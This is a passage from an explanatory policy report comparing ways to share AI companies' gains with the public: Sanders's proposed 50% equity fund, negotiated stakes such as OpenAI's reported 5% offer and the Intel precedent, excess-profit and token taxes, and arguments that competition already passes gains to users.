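A seven-member body within the Treasury, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the members, subject to Senate approval, from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House provide. They would include a labor representative and experts in fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance. They could not own shares in AI companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or join one for five years after leaving the commission.

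The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but the list does not include high returns. Its directors could put these goals ahead of the company's profits despite their usual fiduciary duty, and shareholders could not sue them for it. This makes the votes useful to Sanders, who wants the public to be able to stop AI developments that would destroy jobs. But his two aims can conflict, because a director who blocks a profitable product reduces the money available for everyone's payment.

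The same commission would own half of every competing company. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate the companies and requires it to publish those votes every quarter. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, doubts that the ban would work. Its *An End to AI Competition* argues that directors with identical goals in every boardroom would end up steering the companies the same way. If the directors all voted to delay the same kind of product, for instance, it would be hard to tell whether they had coordinated or had just followed the law.

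### Where the $7 trillion comes from

Sanders's office puts the fund's value at $7 trillion "at current valuations" and says that 5% of it would give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for a population of roughly 340 million.

The $7 trillion figure is harder to check because the announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, gives neither a method nor a list of companies. A fund that owns half of each company would be worth $7 trillion only if the companies were worth $14 trillion together. In June the People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank that supports the plan, estimated that half of Anthropic, OpenAI and a separated Google AI business would be worth just over $1 trillion. Most of the $7 trillion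 must therefore come from chipmakers, cloud companies and other suppliers, and the figure may include the value of businesses that these companies would have to split off before the tax applied. If the fund held only half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic, 5% of the fund would be about $200 a person at recent valuations.

The estimate also assumes that share prices would not react to the tax, but they would probably fall if investors expected the new directors to give up profits. Today's prices may also already be too high. The economist Dean Baker, who criticizes the plan from the left, thinks AI is probably in a massive bubble. He notes that Nvidia's peak value was about 20% of American GDP, compared with less than 6% for Microsoft in the late 1990s. Sanders's office answers that the companies would bear any losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares,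 but if their value fell by half, the yearly payment would also fall by half.

### Where the $1,000 would come from

The fund would hold shares rather than cash, and Sanders told reporters that the $350 billion a year would come from company dividends. He acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. Private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out a total of $700 billion a year. OpenAI would have to pay about $62 billion, or 5% of its $1.25 trillion valuation, which is more than its annual revenue of about $50 billion.

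The fund could sell shares instead. The bill's text provides only that no payment "shall require the sale" of shares, though Roll Call and Axios both reported that it would forbid sales. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest regular sales and say the stake is large enough for the fund to keep its influence. That would work for a few years, but if the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years. It could also borrow against the shares, but someone would eventually have to repay the loans.

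Even if the fund had the cash, the bill would not entitle anyone to a check. It only authorizes Congress to appropriate 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs. That authorization permits the spending, but under the Constitution no money can leave the Treasury until Congress also passes an appropriation. Future Congresses would decide how much to release and how to divide it between direct payments and health care, education, housing or the environment. They could send everyone $1,000, spend all the money on housing, or appropriate nothing.

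## The case for a negotiated public stake

Donald Trump and Sam Altman want AI companies to agree to give or sell the public a few percent of their shares. A company that agrees has no reason to sue, so the government would avoid the fight over expropriation that Sanders's bill would start. The founders would keep control, and investors would lose a few percent instead of half. Trump also sees a political benefit. AI is unpopular in the United States, and he told reporters in June 2026 that if Americans shared in its success, "they're gonna like it better," according to Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"*.

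Altman asked to meet Sanders that month and told him that he too wanted the public to own equity in AI companies, but could not support 50%. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting*, reported that the two men did not resolve this disagreement. A stake of a few percent in the companies would provide money but almost none of the power Sanders wants over them.

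### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI proposed its version of the idea, a Public Wealth Fund, in an April 2026 paper called "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age." The fund would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no investments. It would buy long-term assets in both AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Holding both matters because competition may push most of the gains to the businesses that use AI, and a fund that held only OpenAI shares would miss them.

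The paper doesn't say who would pay for any of this. According to the long extracts in Gardels' *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, it leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out together "how to best seed the Fund." OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page introducing the paper, calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory." Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* criticizes the paper as "marketing copy dressed as policy proposals."

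Gardels quotes a more specific suggestion from Altman, a yearly tax on companies above a certain valuation, equal to 2.5% of their market value and payable in shares. This equity tax is much closer to Sanders's method than to a gift, and after ten years it would leave the fund with about 22% of each company. The 5% that OpenAI later discussed with the government equals about two years of the tax.

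### What the talks produced

Altman had been raising the idea with administration officials for about a year before Trump discussed it publicly. By then, people in the industry were talking about stakes of 1% to 5%, and Trump said that executives from the leading companies would soon visit the White House to discuss a partnership. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) cites an early July Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5%. OpenAI would donate the shares, so taxpayers would not have to buy them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* cites a person familiar with the matter who described the conversations as very preliminary.

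Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5% too, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. None of them publicly agreed. A few days later, PYMNTS (2026) ran the headline *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*. Anthropic does support related policies. Sanders quotes its proposal for "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in A.I.," and Axios cites another for universal investment accounts, with priority for people whose jobs are most exposed to AI. But supporting such a fund in a policy paper doesn't commit Anthropic to giving it any shares.

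Musk's plan gives shares directly to children's accounts rather than to the government. In November 2026, SpaceX said it would put one new share into every active Trump Account, a tax-advantaged investment account for an American child, and Musk promised to match it from his own holdings. If all nearly 70 million accounts qualify, the gift is worth almost $18 billion, or about $255 a child, according to *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* (Lin, 2026). SpaceX's new shares would dilute existing owners by about 0.5% and leave Musk with roughly 82% of the votes.

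The SpaceX gift would tie families to the company's success without making the government a shareholder, but it would also expose them to the company's failures. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* that SpaceX's share price had already fallen about 13% since Musk's first, smaller promise in October. Families generally can't sell donated shares for up to five years.

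As of early December 2026, no frontier AI company, including OpenAI, had announced an agreement to give the government a stake. Altman had begun lobbying for one about a year and a half earlier, so a negotiated stake has not yet proved to be the quick option.

### How the government got a tenth of Intel

The government can move fast when it has something that a company needs. Its 2025 deal with the chipmaker Intel took about two weeks.

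The money came from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that set aside roughly $52 billion to support chipmaking in the United States. Under President Biden, the government awarded Intel grants for new factories, to be paid as the work progressed. In August 2025, Intel was still waiting for $5.7 billion of that money and for $3.2 billion from a separate program to make secure chips for the military. On August 7, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan met with Trump a few days later.

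On August 22, Intel announced that the government would use the $8.9 billion to buy 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake in the company. The price was about a sixth below that day's market price. Intel gave up this stake for money it had expected to receive for nothing. In return, it got more certainty about the payments, and the government dropped its right to reclaim earlier grants or share in the profits from them. Congress did not have to approve any new spending.

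The government got very little power over Intel. It has no board seat and no special access to information, and it promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% at $20 a share, but can use it only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its chip-manufacturing business.

The deal has done well as an investment so far. Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, according to Axios, which would make the stake worth more than $40 billion. Chip stocks as a whole also rose over the same period, but by much less.

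The Intel stake is the largest of about 30 such investments that the Trump administration has announced, worth $26.7 billion in total. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby cite these figures from a tracker by their colleague Jonathan Hillman. The Commerce Department made more than half of the deals, and the rest came from the Defense and Energy departments and the government's international development bank. The companies include miners, nuclear energy firms and makers of quantum computers. What the government can do with a stake depends on the stake's form.

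| Form of stake | What it gives the government | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary shares | A claim on profits and a vote, though a contract can restrict how the government votes | Intel |
| Warrants | A chance to profit if the share price rises, but no vote or dividend until the government buys the shares | Lithium Americas, which gave warrants for 5% of the company and 5% of its main mining project in return for easier terms on a federal loan |
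| Convertible preferred shares | Payment ahead of ordinary shareholders, and a right to exchange the shares for ordinary ones | MP Materials, a rare-earth miner that received $400 million from the Defense Department |
| Golden share | A veto over particular decisions, regardless of how much of the company the government owns | US Steel, which needs the president's consent to move its headquarters or production abroad |

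Unlike most of these companies, OpenAI has no large federal grant to exchange for shares. According to Axios, a deal with AI companies would probably require a new act of Congress. US Steel may be the closer precedent. It gave the government a golden share in return for permission to sell itself to a Japanese rival, and a frontier AI company also needs the government's goodwill more than its money.

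### What 5% of OpenAI would pay each American

At OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 5% of its value every year, the rate in Sanders's plan, each person would get about $9 a year. As with Sanders's fund, the cash would have to come from dividends or share sales. Selling shares should become easier if OpenAI goes public in 2027, as it plans to, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

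Including other companies would raise the payment, but it would still be small. Suppose Anthropic and SpaceX each gave a 5% stake, with Anthropic valued at its November offer price and SpaceX at its price when Musk made his latest pledge. Together with OpenAI's shares, the stakes would be worth about $224 billion, or $660 a person, and could support a payment of about $33 a person each year. To pay everyone $1,000 a year from 5% stakes, the companies would need to be worth about $136 trillion in total, more than the whole world produces in a year.

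Each person would get more if fewer people shared the money. OpenAI and the administration could put the shares into Trump Accounts, an option Axios mentioned. With 70 million accounts, each child would get about $890. A newborn's share would grow to about $2,100 by age 18 if it gained 5% a year after inflation. That would be a welcome gift, but adults who lost their jobs to AI would get nothing.

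A commentary in The Fulcrum argues that a single gift of 5% is too small and would run out after ten years, and calls instead for a permanent fund that the Treasury seeds by selling bonds. The gift could also last if only its returns were spent, but then the payment would stay at around $9 unless OpenAI grew enormously. Supporters can reply that the stake is meant for the case in which AI companies do grow that much. If the companies come to earn a large part of the world's income, a public stake acquired in 2026 will rise with them, and if they don't, there will be less need for it.

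### Whether the gift would buy lenient treatment

The government would profit from OpenAI's growth while regulating the company. When the Financial Times reported the offer, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, and Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government a financial interest in that decision. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the offer a "political move" to gain favor with the administration. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* made the same complaint and called the incentives perverse.

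The direct financial incentive is probably weak. If releasing a model raised OpenAI's value by 10%, the government's stake would gain about $6 billion, less than a thousandth of annual government spending. The government already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits, so it benefits from their growth without owning shares.

Favoritism seems a more serious risk. After the government bought its stake in Intel, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly called other technology leaders, including Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and asked them to consider Intel when they next needed chips. In the podcast with Patterson, Mallaby suggested that Altman hopes for similar help. OpenAI loses money, and investors might be more willing to buy its shares if they thought the government would steer contracts to it. Patterson doubted that OpenAI needed such support, since it can already raise plenty of money.

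Altman has responded to the charge of favoritism by proposing that all the leading companies give a stake. The government would then have no reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic, but it might still prefer both to a small competitor that had given it nothing. It might also regulate the whole industry more leniently. Altman has written that elected representatives "must make the rules," but his saying so wouldn't prevent either problem. Putting the shares directly into citizens' accounts would be better protection, because no official would manage them or take credit for their returns.

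Such accounts would not remove Nolan's worry that ownership would put voters on the industry's side. A payment of $9 a year is unlikely to turn many people against AI regulation, but a stake large enough to matter to a household budget might. Making the plan more generous would therefore strengthen his objection.

### Whether consent under pressure counts

Intel's agreement was legally voluntary, but Tan negotiated it two weeks after the president publicly demanded his resignation, while the government held billions of dollars that Intel was counting on. Trump later told reporters that Tan had come in wanting to keep his job and ended up giving the country $10 billion. Frontier AI companies depend less on grants, but they want federal contracts, permits for data centers and permission to release their models. A company would have to wonder whether refusing to join Altman's plan might put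 these at risk.

Some of the strongest worries about government stakes in large AI companies come from the right. David Sacks has cautioned against them partly because of how a Democratic administration might use them, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*. Once the government owns 5% of a company, a later president could ask for more, or use the shares to press for changes unrelated to money.

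Supporters can point out that Altman proposed the idea himself, so nobody forced it on OpenAI. That is a good reply for OpenAI, but it doesn't apply to the rivals he wants to include. Even at OpenAI, the other owners would bear most of the cost. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the company, would lose about $16 billion of its assets to the public fund. It can refuse, but Altman sits on its board.

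A board might also agree to give up a small stake now to avoid losing a much larger one later. If the alternative is the 50% stake Sanders proposed, giving away 5% is worth it to shareholders only if it lowers the chance of losing the 50% by at least ten percentage points. Sanders's bill had little chance in Congress in 2026, so fear of it alone can hardly justify the gift. Shareholders would have to want something else in return for the $62.5 billion stake, such as public goodwill, government contracts or gentler regulation.

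## The case for taxing the gains in cash

Advocates of cash taxes think a government can share the gains from AI without owning any of the companies. It wouldn't have to value a private company, appoint directors or decide when to sell shares.

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) point out in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that a tax on profit already resembles a block of non-voting shares, because the government receives a fraction of whatever the business earns. Raising the federal corporate tax rate from 21% to 25% would leave shareholders with $75 of every $100 in profit instead of $79, a loss of about 5%. They would give up roughly as much future profit under the 5% stake that OpenAI discussed with the Trump administration, but the tax would also apply to companies that never agreed to give anything.

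A tax is also easier to pass than most laws. Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that companies already know how to file tax returns, governments know how to audit them, and Congress can pass a tax bill by simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. Most other bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. But a simple majority can also cut a tax, as in 2017, when Congress lowered the corporate rate from 35% to 21%. Dynan and colleagues expect public shareholdings to be harder to reverse, which could matter a lot if AI gives company owners more political power.

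### Proposals from Amodei, Anthropic and Senator Kelly

Some support for these taxes comes from people who would pay them. Amodei said in 2025 that the response to AI would involve "taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies" (quoted in Jackson and Kanik, *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, 2026). A year later, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, a large part of the workforce may need long-term income support. He suggested a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, but gave no rates.

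In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) also published an Economic Policy Framework that matches policies to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, Anthropic recommends measures such as investment accounts and wage insurance. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits. It considers new taxes only if unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, and even then it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies." The candidates include a higher capital gains tax, taxes on consumption, and levies on AI use. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also committed $200 million to economic policy research.

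That trigger is very late for a tax meant to share profits, because AI companies could earn enormous sums for years while unemployment stayed at 6%. Anthropic itself had included taxes on automation for a milder scenario in an October 2025 collection of ideas, though it did not necessarily endorse them. Dynan and colleagues warn that waiting could rule out some policies, because the people who benefit from AI would be better able to block them. They suggest that public share purchases could start automatically once capital's share of national income passes a set level. The same trigger would suit a tax, since it responds to the gains themselves.

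Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed an AI Horizon Fund in September 2025. It would spend tech companies' money on workers and infrastructure, according to Axios' *Mark Kelly* (2025). Sources describe the companies' payments differently. His office's announcement, *Kelly Releases AI for America*, refers to "contributions," while Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* calls them taxes. Kelly described the fund as a "partnership" in an interview excerpted in his office's *Kelly Discusses his New AI for America Roadmap*. The fund depends on pledges if companies can refuse to contribute; otherwise, Congress has to decide what to tax.

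### What a government could tax

| Tax base | What the government measures | Who probably bears the cost | How to avoid the tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary profit | Sales minus deductible costs | Mostly shareholders, partly workers and customers | Pay royalties or interest to an affiliate in a low-tax country |
| Excess profit | Profit above a normal return on capital | Shareholders, if the government sets the normal return correctly | Move profit abroad, or overstate the capital |
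| Computing power | Chips owned, hours of use, or electricity | AI companies at first, then their customers | Build data centers somewhere else |
| Tokens sold | The amount of text that models process for customers, or its price | Mostly customers | Run a freely available model on one's own computers |
| Capital gains | The rise in a share's value between purchase and sale | Founders, employees and investors | Keep the shares, borrow against them, and leave them to heirs |

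Existing taxes would capture a fairly small part of the gains. Dynan and colleagues estimate an effective tax rate of about 10% on the returns from new investment, because companies can deduct much of its cost early. For profits above a normal return, they estimate 28%, combining the 21% corporate tax with an effective 9% capital gains tax on what remains. Assuming that AI income is half of each kind, the average is 19%, which they reduce to 15% to allow for evasion. By comparison, the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% on all their income.

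The difference has a large effect on federal debt. In Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario, productivity grows by an extra percentage point a year and all the additional income goes to capital owners. After 30 years, federal debt is lower by 49% of GDP than it would otherwise be. If the same households received the income as a mix of wages and capital income, taxed at 25.9%, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP.

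A tax on computing power would raise money even from companies that report no profit, but it would also discourage companies from building data centers that would earn only a normal return. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) therefore treats it as a fallback while people still consume most of what the economy produces. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use, according to Faivre and Cen. Electricity is easy to meter, but deciding how much of it was used for AI is harder. The same data center may run a search engine and a chatbot, and search results can later become training data.

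*Token Taxes* proposes a surcharge on tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads or writes. Charging it at the point of sale would send the money to the country where people use the model, even if the servers are abroad. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses, as a value-added tax does. Otherwise a bakery that used AI for its bookkeeping would add the tax to the price of bread, or go back to a slower method to avoid it.

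Exempting businesses from a token tax would give up a lot of revenue, since companies such as Anthropic sell mainly to other businesses. A fixed charge per token would also distort the choice between models. A charge of $1 per million tokens would double the price of a model that costs $1 per million but add only 4% to the price of one that costs $25. Taxing a percentage of the price would avoid this problem, but customers would still pay most of the tax. A token tax is therefore a decent way to raise money from AI use, but it would do little to reach the fortunes of AI companies' owners.

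### Taxing only the excess

An excess-profit tax aims at those fortunes more directly. It exempts the normal return, the least that investors would have accepted for putting their money at risk. Korinek and Lockwood argue that a government can tax anything above this heavily without reducing investment, because investors would have gone ahead for less. The formula is:

Tax = rate × (profit − normal return × capital)

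Suppose an AI company earns $60 billion in a year on $400 billion of capital, the normal return is 8% and the tax rate is 50%. The first $32 billion of profit is exempt. The company pays half of the other $28 billion, which is $14 billion, or about $41 for each American. If it also paid the ordinary 21% tax on the full $60 billion, the total would be $26.6 billion, or about $78 each. Dynan and colleagues calculate that a basic income of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion. Funding it would take more than 350 companies each paying $14 billion.

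Raising the normal return from 8% to 12% cuts the tax from $14 billion to $6 billion. Companies would argue for a high figure, with some justification, because investing in AI is risky.

Suppose five companies each invest $80 billion. Four fail, and the fifth earns $60 billion a year. If the normal return is 8%, the survivor's excess profit on its own $80 billion is $53.6 billion. A 50% tax on that excess takes $26.8 billion and leaves the company with $33.2 billion of its earnings. This is a 41.5% return on the survivor's own investment, but only 8.3% on the $400 billion that investors put into all five companies, barely more than the normal return. At a tax rate of 60%, investors would earn about 7% and would have done better not to invest in the companies.

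A government can fix this by sharing losses as well as profits. Korinek and Lockwood describe a cash-flow tax, under which companies deduct investments immediately but can't deduct interest. If the government also paid refunds to companies with losses, it would bear part of the cost of the four failures and could tax the survivor heavily without putting investors off. They add that treating gains and losses equally is hard in practice.

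### What Britain and Norway did

In 1997, Britain's new Labour government imposed a one-time tax on utilities that earlier Conservative governments had privatized. Labour argued that the state had sold them too cheaply and regulated them too loosely. The formula compared each company's sale price with what its later profits suggested it had been worth:

Tax = 23% × (9 × average yearly profit − value at privatization)

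The average covered up to four years after the sale. For example, if the state sold a company for £1 billion and the company then earned £200 million a year after tax, it would owe 23% of £800 million, or £184 million. The tax raised about £5.2 billion in all, which the government spent mainly on a program to help unemployed people into work.

The formula is an excess-profit tax, although it looks like a tax on value. It treats one-ninth of the value at privatization, a return of about 11.1%, as a normal year's profit. The company in the example earned £89 million a year more than that, and its bill was about 52% of its total excess profit over the four years. In *PPL Corp. v. Commissioner* (2013), the US Supreme Court worked through similar algebra and ruled that American companies could credit the British tax against their US taxes because it was in substance a tax on excess profit.

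A tax on past profits can't discourage past investment, and the companies could do little to avoid it. A second such tax works less well because investors expect it. Such a tax may also miss the people who made the money. Some of the utilities' first shareholders had sold at a profit before 1997 and owed nothing, while those who bought from them bore the cost. A similar tax on Anthropic would fall partly on people who paid $83 a share in November 2026 and have gained far less than the early investors.

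Norway taxes oil profits every year. Out of every 100 kroner of profit, the ordinary 22% corporate tax takes 22 kroner, and a special petroleum tax takes 71.8% of the remaining 78, or 56 kroner, for a combined rate of 78%. Norway invests the surplus in its sovereign wealth fund, but the tax would raise just as much if the government spent the money immediately.

Oil companies still invest in Norway because the state shares their costs. Since 2022, they have been able to deduct investments from the special tax at once, and the state pays them the tax value of any losses. In effect, it covers about 56 kroner of every 100 they invest. If a project costs 100 kroner and brings in 120, the company pays 44 of the cost and keeps about 53 of the income, so it still makes 20% on its own money.

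### How AI profits differ from oil profits

A 78% tax would be much harder to collect on AI profits than on Norwegian oil profits because a company can move the rights to an AI model abroad, unlike an oil field. It can transfer them to a subsidiary in Ireland, for example, and pay that subsidiary for using them. Dynan and colleagues think digital businesses may be especially well placed to use tax rules on intellectual property and on the location of income. They also note that a higher tax on mobile capital raises less money and does more damage to growth unless other countries raise theirs too.

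Oil profits are also easier to measure than AI profits. Oil has a world price, a meter records how much leaves the field, and the resource was valuable before anyone drilled for it. AI companies create most of what they sell, through research that often fails, so it's harder to separate excess profit from the reward for taking a risk. Google would also have to divide the profits of its search business between AI and everything else.

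It is also unclear which companies would earn the excess. If AI companies compete hard, most of the benefit may go to their customers through lower prices, or to the makers of scarce chips, who could charge more. Korinek and Lockwood point out that a chipmaker with monopoly profits would be a good target for the same kind of tax. A tax only on companies that train models might raise little money even if AI made others very rich.

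### Whether profits can compensate displaced workers

Jackson and Kanik examine when taxes can leave all workers at least as well off as they were before AI. In their model, AI can replace some workers, such as customer service agents and coders who do routine work. Others, such as machine-learning engineers, build AI and are also useful elsewhere in the economy. A third group, which includes doctors and teachers, works alongside AI without building it or competing with it.

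As AI becomes more productive, it gets cheaper. An employer can use either AI or a replaceable worker for the same task, so that worker's wage falls with the price of AI. Engineers' wages rise faster than the economy grows. If many AI companies compete, none of them makes an excess profit, so a profit tax raises nothing. The government then has to tax the engineers to compensate the replaceable workers.

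A monopolist would keep the price of AI higher and sell less of it. This would slow the fall in wages, but it would also make the whole economy smaller and turn part of the gain into profit. Jackson and Kanik found that early on, even taking all that profit would not cover the workers' losses. The monopolist begins with few sales and a thin margin on each, while wages start falling at once for all replaceable workers, including those who keep their old jobs.

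In their simulation, profit matches the losses once AI is about 5.9 times as productive as when employers began using it. Solving their equations with the same settings also shows how high the tax would have to be. The table gives amounts as percentages of the economy's output before AI.

| AI productivity (1 = when employers first use it) | Wages lost by replaceable workers | Monopolist's profit | Wages gained by AI builders | Profit tax needed to cover the losses |
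| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8% | 3% | 10% | Impossible, even at 100% |
| 5.9 | 19% | 19% | 31% | About 99% |
| 10 | 24% | 32% | 47% | About 75% |
| 25 | 32% | 64% | 87% | About 50% |

With a 50% profit tax, AI would have to become about 25 times as productive before the tax alone could compensate the workers who lose out. Until then, the government would also need to tax the AI builders. Jackson and Kanik show that the builders' gains exceed the other workers' losses throughout the transition, so the gains are always large enough to cover the losses.

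These multiples are not forecasts. The simulation assumes equal numbers of replaceable workers and AI builders, leaves out the doctors and teachers, and assumes the builders need no chips or data centers to make AI. Jackson and Kanik say that taxes on the builders should be understood to include taxes on the owners of chips, energy, land and data. In practice, a chipmaker's shareholders might pay much of the tax instead of engineers.

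Other assumptions make compensation look easier than it would be. Workers in the model move to new tasks immediately and never become unemployed, so they lose only part of their wages. In the model, taxes on wages also don't make anyone work less, and a profit tax below 100% doesn't change what the monopolist produces or where it reports its profits. Compensation only has to restore replaceable workers to their old pay. To give them a constant share of a growing economy, the government would have to keep raising taxes as AI improved.

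### What to tax if wages nearly disappear

Korinek and Lockwood look further ahead, to an economy in which AI does most of the work. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but Anthropic had no input into the paper.) They first work out the most that a government could raise by taxing wages, as a share of output:

Maximum revenue = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5 and capital gets a third of income, taxes on wages could raise at most half of output. If capital gets 90%, they could raise at most about 9.5% of output. American governments now collect about 25% of GDP in taxes of all kinds, so in that case taxes on wages alone could not raise as much as they collect today.

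Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing what people buy. The owners of AI companies would pay when they spent their fortunes, but would not pay more for investing first. Korinek and Lockwood roughly estimate that replacing all current American taxes in this way would take a consumption tax of about 37.5%. Much of the case for this tax depends on the owners eventually spending the money.

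If AI companies reinvest nearly everything, or AI systems come to control resources themselves, a consumption tax would miss most of the wealth. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's choice to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more today leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If growth is fast and people are less willing to wait, the best tax rises to about 11%. They give no weight to the AI systems' own welfare and assume that a higher tax would not make the systems spend their resources faster.

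### When companies lose money and their owners get rich

Supporters of an equity tax object that OpenAI loses money, so a profit tax would collect nothing from it now, however high the rate.

One reply is that the government only has to wait for the profits. Suppose a company loses $10 billion a year for five years and then earns $60 billion a year. American law lets it deduct old losses from up to 80% of each later year's profit. At the 21% corporate tax rate, it would pay about $2.5 billion in its first profitable year, $12.2 billion in the second and $12.6 billion in every year after that. If the profits never come, the company's valuation was too high and there was less to share than people thought. But waiting does little for people who lose their jobs during those five years.

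Norway's method of paying refunds for losses would make the wait longer. At a 50% rate, a company that spent $100 billion more than it took in would receive $50 billion from the government. That may make economic sense, but few politicians would want to defend sending such a check to OpenAI. The government could instead let companies carry their losses forward with interest. This would be worth about as much as a refund to a company that eventually succeeds, but would do nothing for one that fails.

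Taxing the owners would be more direct. If Anthropic's seven co-founders sold all their shares at the November offering price, the top federal rate of 23.8% on long-term gains would bring in about $33 billion, nearly $100 per American. But they have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and donors pay no capital gains tax on shares they give to charity. On the shares they kept, the tax would be less than $7 billion.

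Founders can also avoid selling by borrowing against their shares to pay for their spending, then leaving the shares to their children. Under current law, the heirs can sell without paying income tax on the gains made during the founder's lifetime, although the estate tax may still apply. The law professor Zachary Liscow, whose plan Dynan and colleagues cite, would end that rule and raise the top income tax rate and the corporate rate. He argues that none of this requires new constitutional theories or complicated valuations of private companies.

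Liscow's changes would collect the money when founders sell or die, which could be decades away. Taxing unsold shares every year would collect it sooner, but Dynan and colleagues consider it unclear whether the Constitution allows a federal tax on wealth. Founders of private companies would also need cash to pay the tax on shares they may not be able to sell.

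## The case for letting competition spread the gains

Some critics of these plans think the public already gets most of the gains from AI, as customers. When several companies sell similar products, each has to improve its own or charge less, so users get gains it would otherwise keep as profit. Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, makes this argument in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He calls the AI market very competitive and says owners can make money only by serving consumers better or more cheaply than their rivals. He thinks people whose work the companies copied illegally should sue for damages.

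Two think tanks add that public ownership would weaken this competition. The American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* points out that AI models routinely overtake one another and lose the lead just as quickly. It warns that companies with a government shareholder could use that connection to get rules that keep out new competitors. In *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, the free-market R Street Institute argues that Sanders's bill would deter investment and give China the lead in AI. R Street also says the bill would take money from companies' gross receipts, but this is wrong because companies would pay the tax in new shares.

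David Sacks opposes public ownership mainly because he fears that a government in control of AI would use it to watch citizens and rewrite history, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*. He also blamed AI executives for talking up the technology's dangers without explaining its benefits.

Even if users get most of the gains, a government could tax what the companies keep. The case against such a tax also depends on the claim that it would leave users worse off, by shrinking the industry or driving it abroad.

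### How much innovators usually keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the total benefit from their innovations after the Second World War, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*. He treated an innovation as a fall in the cost of making something. An innovator that lowers its price by less than its costs fall earns extra profit, which shrinks as competitors catch up. Using data on American businesses outside farming, he estimated that the innovator's share started at 7% and judged that the extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year.

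Suppose an innovation saves $100 a year forever. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third, and customers get the rest. At a discount rate of 9%, which reproduces Nordhaus's result, the total savings are worth about $1,111 today, and the innovator's share is worth $24.

This is an average over half a century and thousands of products, and AI companies may keep a much larger share. If one kept 30% of the benefit at first and lost only 5% of that profit a year, it would end up with about 19% of the total benefit.

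Investors seem to expect something closer to the second case. OpenAI and Anthropic are worth about $2.75 trillion together at their November valuations. If that were 2.2% of the benefit from their innovations, the total benefit would be $125 trillion, or roughly a year of world output. Nordhaus did a similar check on the dot-com boom and found that the rise of about $6 trillion in the value of "new economy" companies between 1995 and 2000 would make sense if they could keep 90% of the benefits they created. Many of those share prices then collapsed. Either AI companies will keep far more of the benefits than innovators usually do, or the total benefits will be enormous, or investors are paying too much.

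### What people gain from using AI

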